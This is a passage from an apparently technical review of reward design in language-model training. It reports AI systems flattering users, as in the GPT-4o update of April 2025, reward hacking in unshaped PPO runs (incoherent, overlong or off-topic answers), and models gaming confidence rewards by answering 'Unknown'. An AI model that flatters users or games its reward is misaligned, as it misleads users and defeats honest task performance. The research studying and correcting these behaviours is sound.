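Here p is the starting model's probability of agreeing with the false belief, m₁ is the average of exp(r / β) over its agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the normalising sum defined earlier. Sycophancy on a prompt rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. If the starting model almost never agrees, p(1 − p) is close to zero, and agreement changes little unless the reward gap is large relative to β.

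Under weak pressure, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. Under strong pressure, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards, so sycophancy can fall instead. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer receives a reward of 1. Nine in ten correcting answers get 0, and the rest are excellent and get 3, so correcting answers average only 0.3. With weak pressure (β = 2), agreement rises to 55 per cent. With strong pressure (β = 0.5), it falls to 15 per cent because the policy concentrates on the excellent corrections. A similar theorem covers best-of-n selection.

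The researchers then trace the reward gap to the raters. For each pair of an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they convert the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer into log-odds, then average over all pairs. Log-odds in the Bradley–Terry model are score differences, so this average equals the gap in mean reward if the model fits the raters' preferences exactly and the data are unlimited. If the fit is imperfect, the raters' bias guarantees a gap only when it is large enough to outweigh the error.

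A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee that the learned reward will favour it. Suppose 95 per cent of agreeing answers beat a correction with probability 0.6, and the other 5 per cent are so bad that they win only once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57 per cent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.08, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

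To see how common the gap is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's mistaken guess or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with three public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the reward models may have been responding partly to differences in style, because the two sets of answers were produced with different instructions.

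They also tested whether the gap predicts behaviour. On prompts where the reward was higher for agreement, best-of-n selection chose sycophantic answers more often as n grew, and on prompts where it was higher for correction, it chose them less often. A public model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from, but this compares a model before and after training, not models with equal scores.

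Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false stance:

λ = max(0, β · log(m₁ / m₀))

They prove that, of all policies no more sycophantic than the starting model, this gives the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy. In the business-plan example with a feedback weight of 1.0, the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the agreeable answer's advantage and returns agreement to 50 per cent. With a feedback weight of 0.4, the penalty is zero because training already reduces agreement.

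Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with a single penalty λ for all prompts. Both versions need a program that can recognise agreement with a false belief, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's mistakes. The researchers did not test the correction in training, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection by subtracting an agreement score.

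### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when tested individually. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

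OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The weighted sum would have this effect, because adding a signal reduces the relative influence of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. In the business-plan example, a moderate increase in the feedback weight made agreement the more common answer. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such raters produce more sycophantic rewards because they may believe a mistake in their own question, but have not tested this.

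OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It also reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal contributed, because several things changed at once and OpenAI published neither the weights nor results with individual changes removed.

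The checks before release did not stop the update. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users, people seemed to like the new model. Those tests draw on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on these measures, so they were unlikely to show that it was too eager to please.

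Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

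The company's first explanation, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users more control over the model's personality. The fuller account added changes to the release process:

- Problems with behaviour, including personality, can now block a release, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
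- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the checks before deployment.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision, and some updates get an optional early trial with volunteers.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and describes their known limitations.

Most of these measures make it more likely that someone will notice a bad mix of rewards before release, but they don't determine what the mix should be.

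### The goblins

A reward can also produce a habit that no one thought to look for. After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was oddly familiar with users. A safety researcher who had noticed strange metaphors asked the team to include "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions rose again with GPT-5.4.

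The company then found that the creatures appeared mostly in responses to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. This setting produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. The setting instructed the model to use playful language, which could explain some of the difference without any effect from training.

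To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare how each reward signal had scored answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, scoring answers with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. In effect, the audit estimated the sign of the covariance between the use of these words and that reward signal. It can't separate the effect of the words themselves from that of other playful features in the same answers, but either effect would make the words more common.

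The training software applied this reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples with and without the Nerdy prompt. The covariance rule does not predict this spread because it assumes a separate policy for each prompt. A network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so a style it learns in one setting can carry over to others.

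OpenAI says the habit can also spread through supervised fine-tuning, when developers reuse some of a model's own answers as examples. If those answers contain goblins, the next starting model is more likely to mention them even before reinforcement learning begins. In the formula, the habit has moved from the reward r into the starting model π₀, so removing the reward won't erase it. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins. Further investigation found related habits involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

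This is good evidence about where the habit came from, but it isn't a matched comparison, because successive GPT models differ in many ways and OpenAI did not report a training run that was identical except for the Nerdy reward. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction.

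## When reward shaping changes behaviour and when it does not

Reward shaping means adding terms to a reward or transforming it to guide training. Common targets include answer length, format, style, readability and progress on intermediate steps, according to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*. A length penalty or a format bonus normally changes the optimal policy, and developers usually add it for that reason. One special kind of shaping does fit the survey's description of steering a model "without substantially altering the optimal policy".

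### The potential-based shaping theorem

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the learner little guidance during the task. Bonuses for progress can help, but they can also teach the wrong behaviour. In one early experiment, a program learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each loop.

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state the learner can be in. A move from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

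F(s, s′) = γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ, which is at most 1, shrinks a reward for every step it lies in the future. Φ must be zero in any state where the task ends. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F does not change which policies are best, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) recount in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*.

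Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, apply the theorem to language models. The starting state s₀ is the prompt, and each new token moves the model to a new state, which consists of the prompt and the answer so far. If the answer has T tokens, the discounted bonuses add up to

Σ γᵗ · [γ · Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀ · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

with the sum running from t = 0 to T − 1. Each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The last potential is zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀), the same for every answer to the prompt.

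Suppose γ = 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.5. One three-token answer passes through potentials of 0.8 and 0.2 before ending at 0, so its bonuses are +0.3, −0.6 and −0.2. Another passes through 0.9 and 1.5 before ending at 0, so its bonuses are +0.4, +0.6 and −1.5. Both sets of bonuses add up to −0.5.

The result also holds with a KL penalty. In the formula for the best policy, π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), the shaping multiplies both the exponential and Z(x) by exp(−Φ(x) / β), so the probabilities don't change. Conversely, at a fixed β, two rewards lead to the same best policy only if they differ by a constant on each prompt, because the ratio between two answers' probabilities depends on the difference between their rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove a related result for training that rewards randomness in the policy, which is closely related to the KL penalty. Potential-based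 shaping preserves the best policy there, but rescaling the reward generally does not.

### When the final potential is not zero

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for potential-based shaping: the discount in the bonus must match the one used in training, and the final potential must be zero. If the potential Φ is 0.01 times the number of tokens written so far, and the designer forgets to set it to zero at the end, the bonuses add up to 0.01 times the answer's length, so the reward favours longer answers. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) explains more generally that the leftover term depends on the final state, which depends on the policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a learned potential will not necessarily be zero at the end, so designers have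 to impose the condition themselves.

*Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that spreads the reward model's final score over the answer's tokens, in proportion to the reward model's attention to each one. The paper presents this as potential-based shaping. In its first formula, though, the potential rises to the full score by the end of the answer, and the language model also receives the original score, so the total doubles. Doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged if there is no KL penalty, but if there is one, it has the same effect as halving the penalty's coefficient, β. The paper's second formula keeps the total the same by taking a weighted average of the spread-out and original rewards.

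Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect how quickly training reaches it. Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training with their method. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several classic algorithms, potential-based shaping produces the same updates as starting the learner with different estimates of how good each action is. This different starting point could matter if developers stop training early. In basic GRPO, which uses one total reward per answer, shaping loses even this effect, because it adds the same constant to every answer's reward and so raises the group average by the same amount.

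### Length penalties, format bonuses and other added terms

Most shaping terms for language models depend on the finished answer, so they don't reduce to a constant. Adding a term h(x, y) to the reward multiplies each answer's probability by exp(h(x, y) / β) before renormalising. A format bonus therefore makes every correctly formatted answer more likely, relative to the rest, by the same factor.

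Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, a length penalty subtracts 0.001 per token, and β = 0.1. A correct answer of 200 tokens then scores 0.8 and a correct answer of 500 tokens scores 0.5. The penalty multiplies the odds of the shorter answer relative to the longer one by e³, or about 20. This would not change the model's accuracy, because both answers are correct. But if a hard question needs 1,500 tokens of reasoning, the penalty makes a wrong guess of 200 tokens score higher (−0.2) than the correct answer (−0.5).

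Yang and colleagues describe several ways to control length:

- ThinkPrune gives zero reward to any answer over a token limit and tightens the limit in later rounds. Within the limit, this rule gives no extra reward for being shorter.
- DAPO applies a penalty that grows with the overrun once an answer passes a threshold.
- LCPO puts a length budget in the prompt and trains the model to respect it.
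- LEASH raises the penalty when answers exceed the target length and relaxes it when they are shorter.

The discount factor, γ, can have a similar effect. Almost all language-model training sets it to 1. With γ = 0.999, a reward of 1 at the end is worth 0.91 at the start of a 100-token answer but only 0.37 at the start of a 1,000-token one, so training favours short answers even without an explicit length penalty.

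*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of reward functions written by language models, notes that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay the end of a task. Giving a bonus only once, when the learner reaches a milestone, avoids repeated bonuses but can still change which attempts receive the most reward.

### Transformations that keep the ranking

Developers also transform the rewards themselves. This can change the policy even when the reward model's ranking of answers stays the same, because it can change the gaps between rewards.

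Suppose the starting model gives two answers with equal probability, their rewards are 1 and 3, and β = 1. The best policy then gives the better answer e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. A sigmoid centred on 1, σ(r − 1), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), changes the rewards to 0.50 and 0.88. The best policy now gives the better answer only e^0.38, or about 1.5, times as often, so that answer's share falls from 88 to 59 per cent.

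Lowering β to 0.19 would restore the original odds between two answers, but no single β would do this for three. If a third answer has a reward of 5, the original reward also favours it over the second by 7.4 to 1. The sigmoid changes its reward to 0.98, only 0.10 above the second answer's, so at β = 0.19 the odds between them are just 1.7 to 1. The sigmoid therefore keeps most of the incentive to avoid poor answers but removes most of the incentive to seek very high scores. A hard cap removes all incentive to score above it, because every answer above the cap gets the same reward and the best policy keeps those answers in the same proportions as the starting model did.

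The centre of the sigmoid matters because only differences between Bradley–Terry scores have meaning. If the two scores were 11 and 13 instead of 1 and 3, an uncentred sigmoid would map them to values about 0.00001 apart, leaving almost nothing to learn from. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) therefore subtracts the score of a reference answer before applying the logarithm of a sigmoid, which makes further improvements to an already good answer count for less.

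*InfAlign* (2024) replaces each score with a number between 0 and 1 that reflects where the answer ranks among the starting model's own answers. Any two reward models that rank answers identically then give identical rewards, even if their original scores were spaced differently. This would remove the difference that Razin and colleagues found between such models.

A change to the penalty can have the same effect as a change to the reward. The usual KL penalty averages over the policy's answers, but another version averages over the starting model's answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proves that this second version gives the same best policy as the usual penalty combined with a transformed reward that ranks answers in the same order. In the two-answer example, that policy would favour the better answer by 4.2 to 1.

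### Preference As Reward

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested a centred sigmoid in training. Their method, Preference As Reward (PAR), uses the reward

r′(x, y) = (1 / M) · Σ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ))

where y₁ to y_M are reference answers from the starting model. Each term is the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. The researchers used ten references per prompt by default, but one worked about as well.

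Their first design rule is that the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make it hard for PPO's value model to predict future rewards, and the resulting advantages can cause overly aggressive updates. The second is that the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found reward hacking more likely at high scores. In their data, the reward model's preferences initially tracked the win rates from an AI judge, but the relationship weakened once the predicted probability of winning passed about 0.8. A sigmoid that started slowly and then rose steeply did worse early in training and led to reward hacking later.

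The main experiment used PPO to train Gemma2-2B for one pass through about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward model ranked about 70 per cent of test pairs correctly. The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. Win rates are against the fine-tuned starting model and are adjusted for length.

| Reward used in PPO | Win rate | Length relative to starting model |
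|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Log-sigmoid, centred | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1.2 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Four other methods, including clipping and standardising the reward, also ended with win rates near zero. During a second training pass, PAR's win rate stayed fairly stable, while those of the weight-averaged and min–max methods declined.

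Without shaping, the reward kept rising as the win rate fell. Fu and colleagues identified three patterns in the answers. Some strung together impressive words without making sense. For example, a request for slides on chips in aerospace produced "celestial gardens" and "holographic compass landmarks". Others were far too long, and some stayed on topic but ignored the question. One model was asked to compare the price of a Caribbean trip with one to Las Vegas, and it praised Caribbean beaches at length instead.

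The researchers then compared PAR with the unshaped reward on four base models, using a set of conversations about helpfulness, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. With PPO, the unshaped Gemma2-9B run began reward hacking after about 1,500 steps, and its win rate eventually fell to zero. The unshaped Llama 3.1 8B run also collapsed, while PAR kept the win rate above 60 per cent. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward caused a collapse and PAR made little difference.

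PAR also mattered less with GRPO, which has no value model to destabilise. Both Gemma2-2B runs were stable. On Llama, the unshaped run's win rate fell from about 68 to 52 per cent, while PAR's fell only to about 62. On Qwen, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead, at 84 per cent against PAR's 81. PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint in a run. Its main benefit was to give developers more time to stop training before the model got worse.

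These experiments isolate the choice of reward, but most of the resulting models had win rates too different for a matched comparison. The two Qwen models trained with GRPO had closer win rates, but the researchers did not report how their answers differed. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the sigmoid's shape. Squeezing rewards into a narrow range makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, and in a separate test, raising the penalty's coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate of unshaped PPO. Min–max rescaling, which has no curve, came within 4 points of PAR after one pass, so the second pass is better evidence for the sigmoid.

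### Removing a bias from the reward model

PAR weakens the effect of every high score, whatever the reason for it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) instead try to remove particular biases from a trained reward model. Their method, which they call mechanistic reward shaping, works on the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score.

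To find a length bias, for example, they collect the activations for long correct answers and for short correct answers to the same questions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p. They then change each new answer's activation vector h to

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p

and let the reward model compute its score from h′. With α = 1, this removes everything in h that points along p. If the final layer is linear, the change is equivalent to subtracting a term from the reward in proportion to how strongly the activations show the trait. The subtracted term varies between answers, so it can change the best policy.

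The team tested five public reward models, four recent ones and an older one based on DeBERTa.

| Bias | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The older model favoured long answers; several newer ones penalised them, even when correct | Much smaller |
| Uncertainty | All five preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one | Smaller in all five |
| Position | Preferences shifted by 2 to 28 per cent with the order of the options | Smaller in three of the five |
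| Sycophancy | The models preferred a user's wrong suggestion on 24 to 63 per cent of questions they could otherwise answer | Lower only with trade-offs, such as less agreement with correct users |
| Model style | Scores correlated weakly with how typical an answer was of a particular language model | Not solved |

The sycophancy result suggests why some biases are hard to remove with this method. Agreeing with a user who is right is useful, but the reward models seem to represent it in much the same way as agreeing with a user who is wrong, so removing one direction affects both.

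The corrections barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which was 70.1 per cent before and between 69.3 and 70.1 per cent after, depending on the correction. Fein and colleagues also used the length correction in best-of-64 selection on school maths problems. Averaged over the five reward models, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent, while the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. This is close to a matched comparison of reward models, but the researchers did not train a policy on the corrected rewards, and a policy under training might find other ways to exploit them.

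### Can the policy exploit the shaping itself?

Yang and colleagues warn that every added shaping term gives the policy something new to exploit, and argue that sparse rewards are therefore harder to hack. Fein and colleagues' results on length partly support this. Developers had trained the newer reward models on data chosen to avoid a preference for long answers, and several of those models scored short wrong answers above long correct ones. A policy trained on such a reward could score higher by giving shorter but less accurate answers.

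The risk depends on the kind of shaping. A correct potential-based term adds the same total to every answer, so it cannot favour one answer over another. A sigmoid does not reward any new trait, but it leaves the reward model's mistakes in the ranking. This may be why PAR slowed the decline on Llama under GRPO without stopping it. Leaving the reward unshaped is also risky, since the unshaped PPO runs produced some of the worst answers in those experiments.

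Restricting when a reward term applies can also help. For example, Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers, so a short wrong answer got no extra reward.

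## How rewards for correct answers affect confidence, abstention and refusal

Even a reward for correctness alone affects how a model handles questions it can't answer. Suppose a verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model has a probability p of being right, a guess gets p on average and "I don't know" gets 0, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. The reward also doesn't depend on stated confidence, so a lucky guess gets 1 whether the model calls it a guess or a certainty.

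Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, measured how rewarding only correctness affects abstention. They trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, to answer questions from source paragraphs, with two paragraphs per question removed at random. On the hardest questions, the model declined to answer 41.7 per cent of the time before training and 0.3 per cent after. Its accuracy rose from 9 to 17 per cent, but wrong answers, not counting abstentions, rose from about 49 to 83 per cent.

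Confidence tends to rise too. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training with a correctness reward. The reward doesn't depend on confidence, so the cause must be indirect. The covariance rule suggests a possible cause. If a model's more confident answers are right more often, confidence covaries positively with reward, and training increases it. In models that also learn from human choices, raters who prefer confident answers can raise confidence further.

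### A reward for honest confidence

One remedy is to penalise wrong answers. In a scheme that Tan and colleagues take from earlier work by Kalai and others, a right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), where t is a threshold the developer chooses. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the model's probability of being right, p, is above t. If t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3, so a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 by answering, compared with 0 by abstaining.

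Another remedy is to have the model state a confidence c between 0 and 1, and to reward it for getting that number right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The reward is

r = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which dates from 1950 and was first a measure of weather forecasts. Averaging over the two outcomes gives

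p · [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) · c² = p² − (c − p)²

The last term is zero only when c = p, so the model's average reward is highest when it states p as its confidence. That reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.6, the model averages 0.36 by stating 60 per cent confidence, 0.20 by stating 100 per cent and 0 by stating zero.

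The two remedies are closely related. Stating a confidence of c is like agreeing to answer at every threshold t below c. Adding up the first scheme's rewards over those thresholds, each weighted by 2(1 − t), gives exactly the RLCR reward. Tan and colleagues prove the general version of this relationship.

Abstaining with a confidence of 0 earns a reward of 0 under RLCR, so the model gains nothing by it. But RLCR weakens the incentive to try hard questions. When the model has a 10 per cent chance of being right, an attempt earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0.1 when only correctness is rewarded. This may be why, in Tan and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-4B still abstained on 25 per cent of the hardest questions after training with RLCR, compared with 6 per cent after training on correctness alone.

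### The RLCR experiments

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B using GRPO with no KL penalty, once with the correctness reward and once with RLCR. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA and require combining facts from two paragraphs. The team removed one, both or neither of these paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

They measured confidence in two ways. Expected calibration error sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by the number of answers in each. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that stated confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

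| | Correctness reward | RLCR |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other tests: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other tests: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other tests: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the model trained with the correctness reward was right 63 per cent of the time and overconfident by 37 points, which is what a model would get by claiming certainty every time. On the six other tests, which cover trivia, science, common sense and maths, the untrained model had a calibration error of 0.40. The correctness reward increased this error, while RLCR reduced it to 0.21, which is still large.

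Two further runs on 15,000 maths problems gave a similar result. The correctness reward produced 72.9 per cent accuracy on maths with a calibration error of 0.26, while RLCR produced 72.7 per cent with an error of 0.10. On unfamiliar subjects, RLCR halved the calibration error but lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. Adding a short round of fine-tuning on written analyses of uncertainty improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar subjects from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent.

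These comparisons are nearly matched, but the models differed in their prompts as well as their rewards. RLCR's prompt told the model to analyse its uncertainty and state a confidence, while the other model trained without these instructions and stated a confidence only at test time. To separate the effect of the reward from that of the written analysis, Damani and colleagues tested both HotpotQA models with and without the analysis.

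| Training reward | Analysis at test time | Accuracy | Calibration error | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | Yes | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| RLCR | No | 61.7% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness | Yes | 62.3% | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness | No | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |

Asking for an analysis helped both models a little, but training made far more difference. The ablation changes only the test prompt, so it can't show how a model would behave if it had stated its confidence during training with a correctness reward.

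Tan and colleagues' experiments fill that gap, because all their models state a confidence during training. Three of their rewards gave Gemma 4 E2B almost the same accuracy (43.1, 43.0 and 43.5 per cent), but its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 39, 9 and 2 points respectively. Stating honest confidence is optimal under all three rewards, but they penalise overclaiming to different degrees, and the first is close to a plain correctness reward.

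### Good calibration from a few confidence values

In other experiments, RLCR reduced accuracy more. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained three models on maths with the same hyperparameters for both rewards. RLCR lowered average accuracy from 66.6 to 66.0 per cent for Qwen3-8B, from 56.9 to 54.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 59.5 to 52.1 for a Llama model previously trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Three of the six maths tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the Llama model's drop is too large to treat the two rewards as equally accurate. Calibration error fell for all three models.

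A low calibration error can also be misleading. On Big-Math, the set closest to the training problems, Lee and Lee's Qwen2.5-7B model trained with RLCR was right 66 per cent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.03. On the easier GSM8K, it was right 90 per cent of the time but had a calibration error of 0.24. A model with the same accuracy that stated 66 per cent confidence on every question would have almost the same calibration errors.

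In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found a likely cause in how models state confidence before reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of their answers, and usually gave one of a few high values. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, calibration error fell, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, didn't rise. The model had only shifted between a few values it already used often. After training, its success rate was 39.1 per cent lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower.

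The probabilities of rare confidence values change slowly, as those of rare answers do, because the update is probability times advantage. Suppose the honest confidence is 0.3, but the model outputs 0.9 in 99 per cent of cases and 0.3 in the rest. The update in favour of 0.3 is then about 0.0036. If the model used the two values equally often, the update would be 0.09, which is 25 times as large.

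Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model to use the whole range before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target halfway between the success rate and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40 per cent of the answers are right, the right ones get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. They then train the model on an equal number of examples at each target, but use the reasoning only from right answers. Across five reinforcement learning methods, this improved calibration and AUROC at similar accuracy.

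Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, adds a second confidence score, for the model's reasoning. It penalises a gap between the two scores when the answer is right, and confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of Qwen2.5-7B's lost accuracy and over half of the Llama model's, and lowered calibration error further. The researchers then randomly shuffled Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidences among its answers. Calibration error on maths rose only from 0.18 to 0.19, even though shuffled confidences can't identify which answers are wrong. Most of the low error must therefore have come from the model having about the right overall level of confidence.

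The Brier score, for which lower is better, can mislead in a different way, because it can improve as a model's accuracy falls. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of being right on every question and reports that chance as its confidence, its average Brier score is 0.24. At 10 per cent, the average is 0.09. In an extreme case, Tan and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E2B on the Brier term alone. Its accuracy fell from 30 per cent to zero, while its Brier score improved from 0.41 to 0.003.

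### Rewards that make giving up pay

Some confidence rewards favor abstaining over trying to answer. If the reward is the Brier term alone, a model can say "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 and receive 0, the highest possible reward. Adding a correctness reward removes this incentive only if the confidence term isn't too large. If the Brier term is doubled, a model that has probability p of being correct and reports p as its confidence receives an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. With a logarithmic penalty, the average reward is negative when p is below about 0.65.

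Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. They looked for it by training Qwen2.5-3B on the HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, using different rewards. The last three columns show accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | If right | If wrong | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| With Brier term | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
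| With doubled Brier term | 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| With logarithmic term | 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier term alone | −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The doubled Brier term did proportionally the most damage on hard questions, where the reward most favors giving up. On one question near the end of training, the model answered "Hog" in two of eight attempts, with confidences of 60 and 70 out of 100. In the other six it wrote "Unknown" or something similar, with a confidence of 0. A user may well prefer "Unknown" when the evidence is missing, but the test counts it as wrong.

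Whether a model learns to exploit the loophole depends on the data and the model. The doubled Brier term barely reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on one set of maths problems but reduced it to zero on a harder set. Qwen3-4B trained on the same harder set without learning to exploit the loophole.

Even a sound reward can fail for a reason unrelated to its design. In some runs, including one with the ordinary Brier term, the model's stated confidence stayed near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy improved. In one answer, the model wrote that a source directly supported its conclusion, then gave a confidence of 10 out of 100. Tan and colleagues think the model mistakenly treated the scale as 0 to 10. Most repeat runs didn't have this problem, and the team used those for its main results.

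### Rewarding a safe fallback

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards the decision to stop. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and b, a number between 0 and 1, for a safe fallback such as abstaining or undoing a change. Trying has a higher expected reward than the fallback only if the chance of success is above b.

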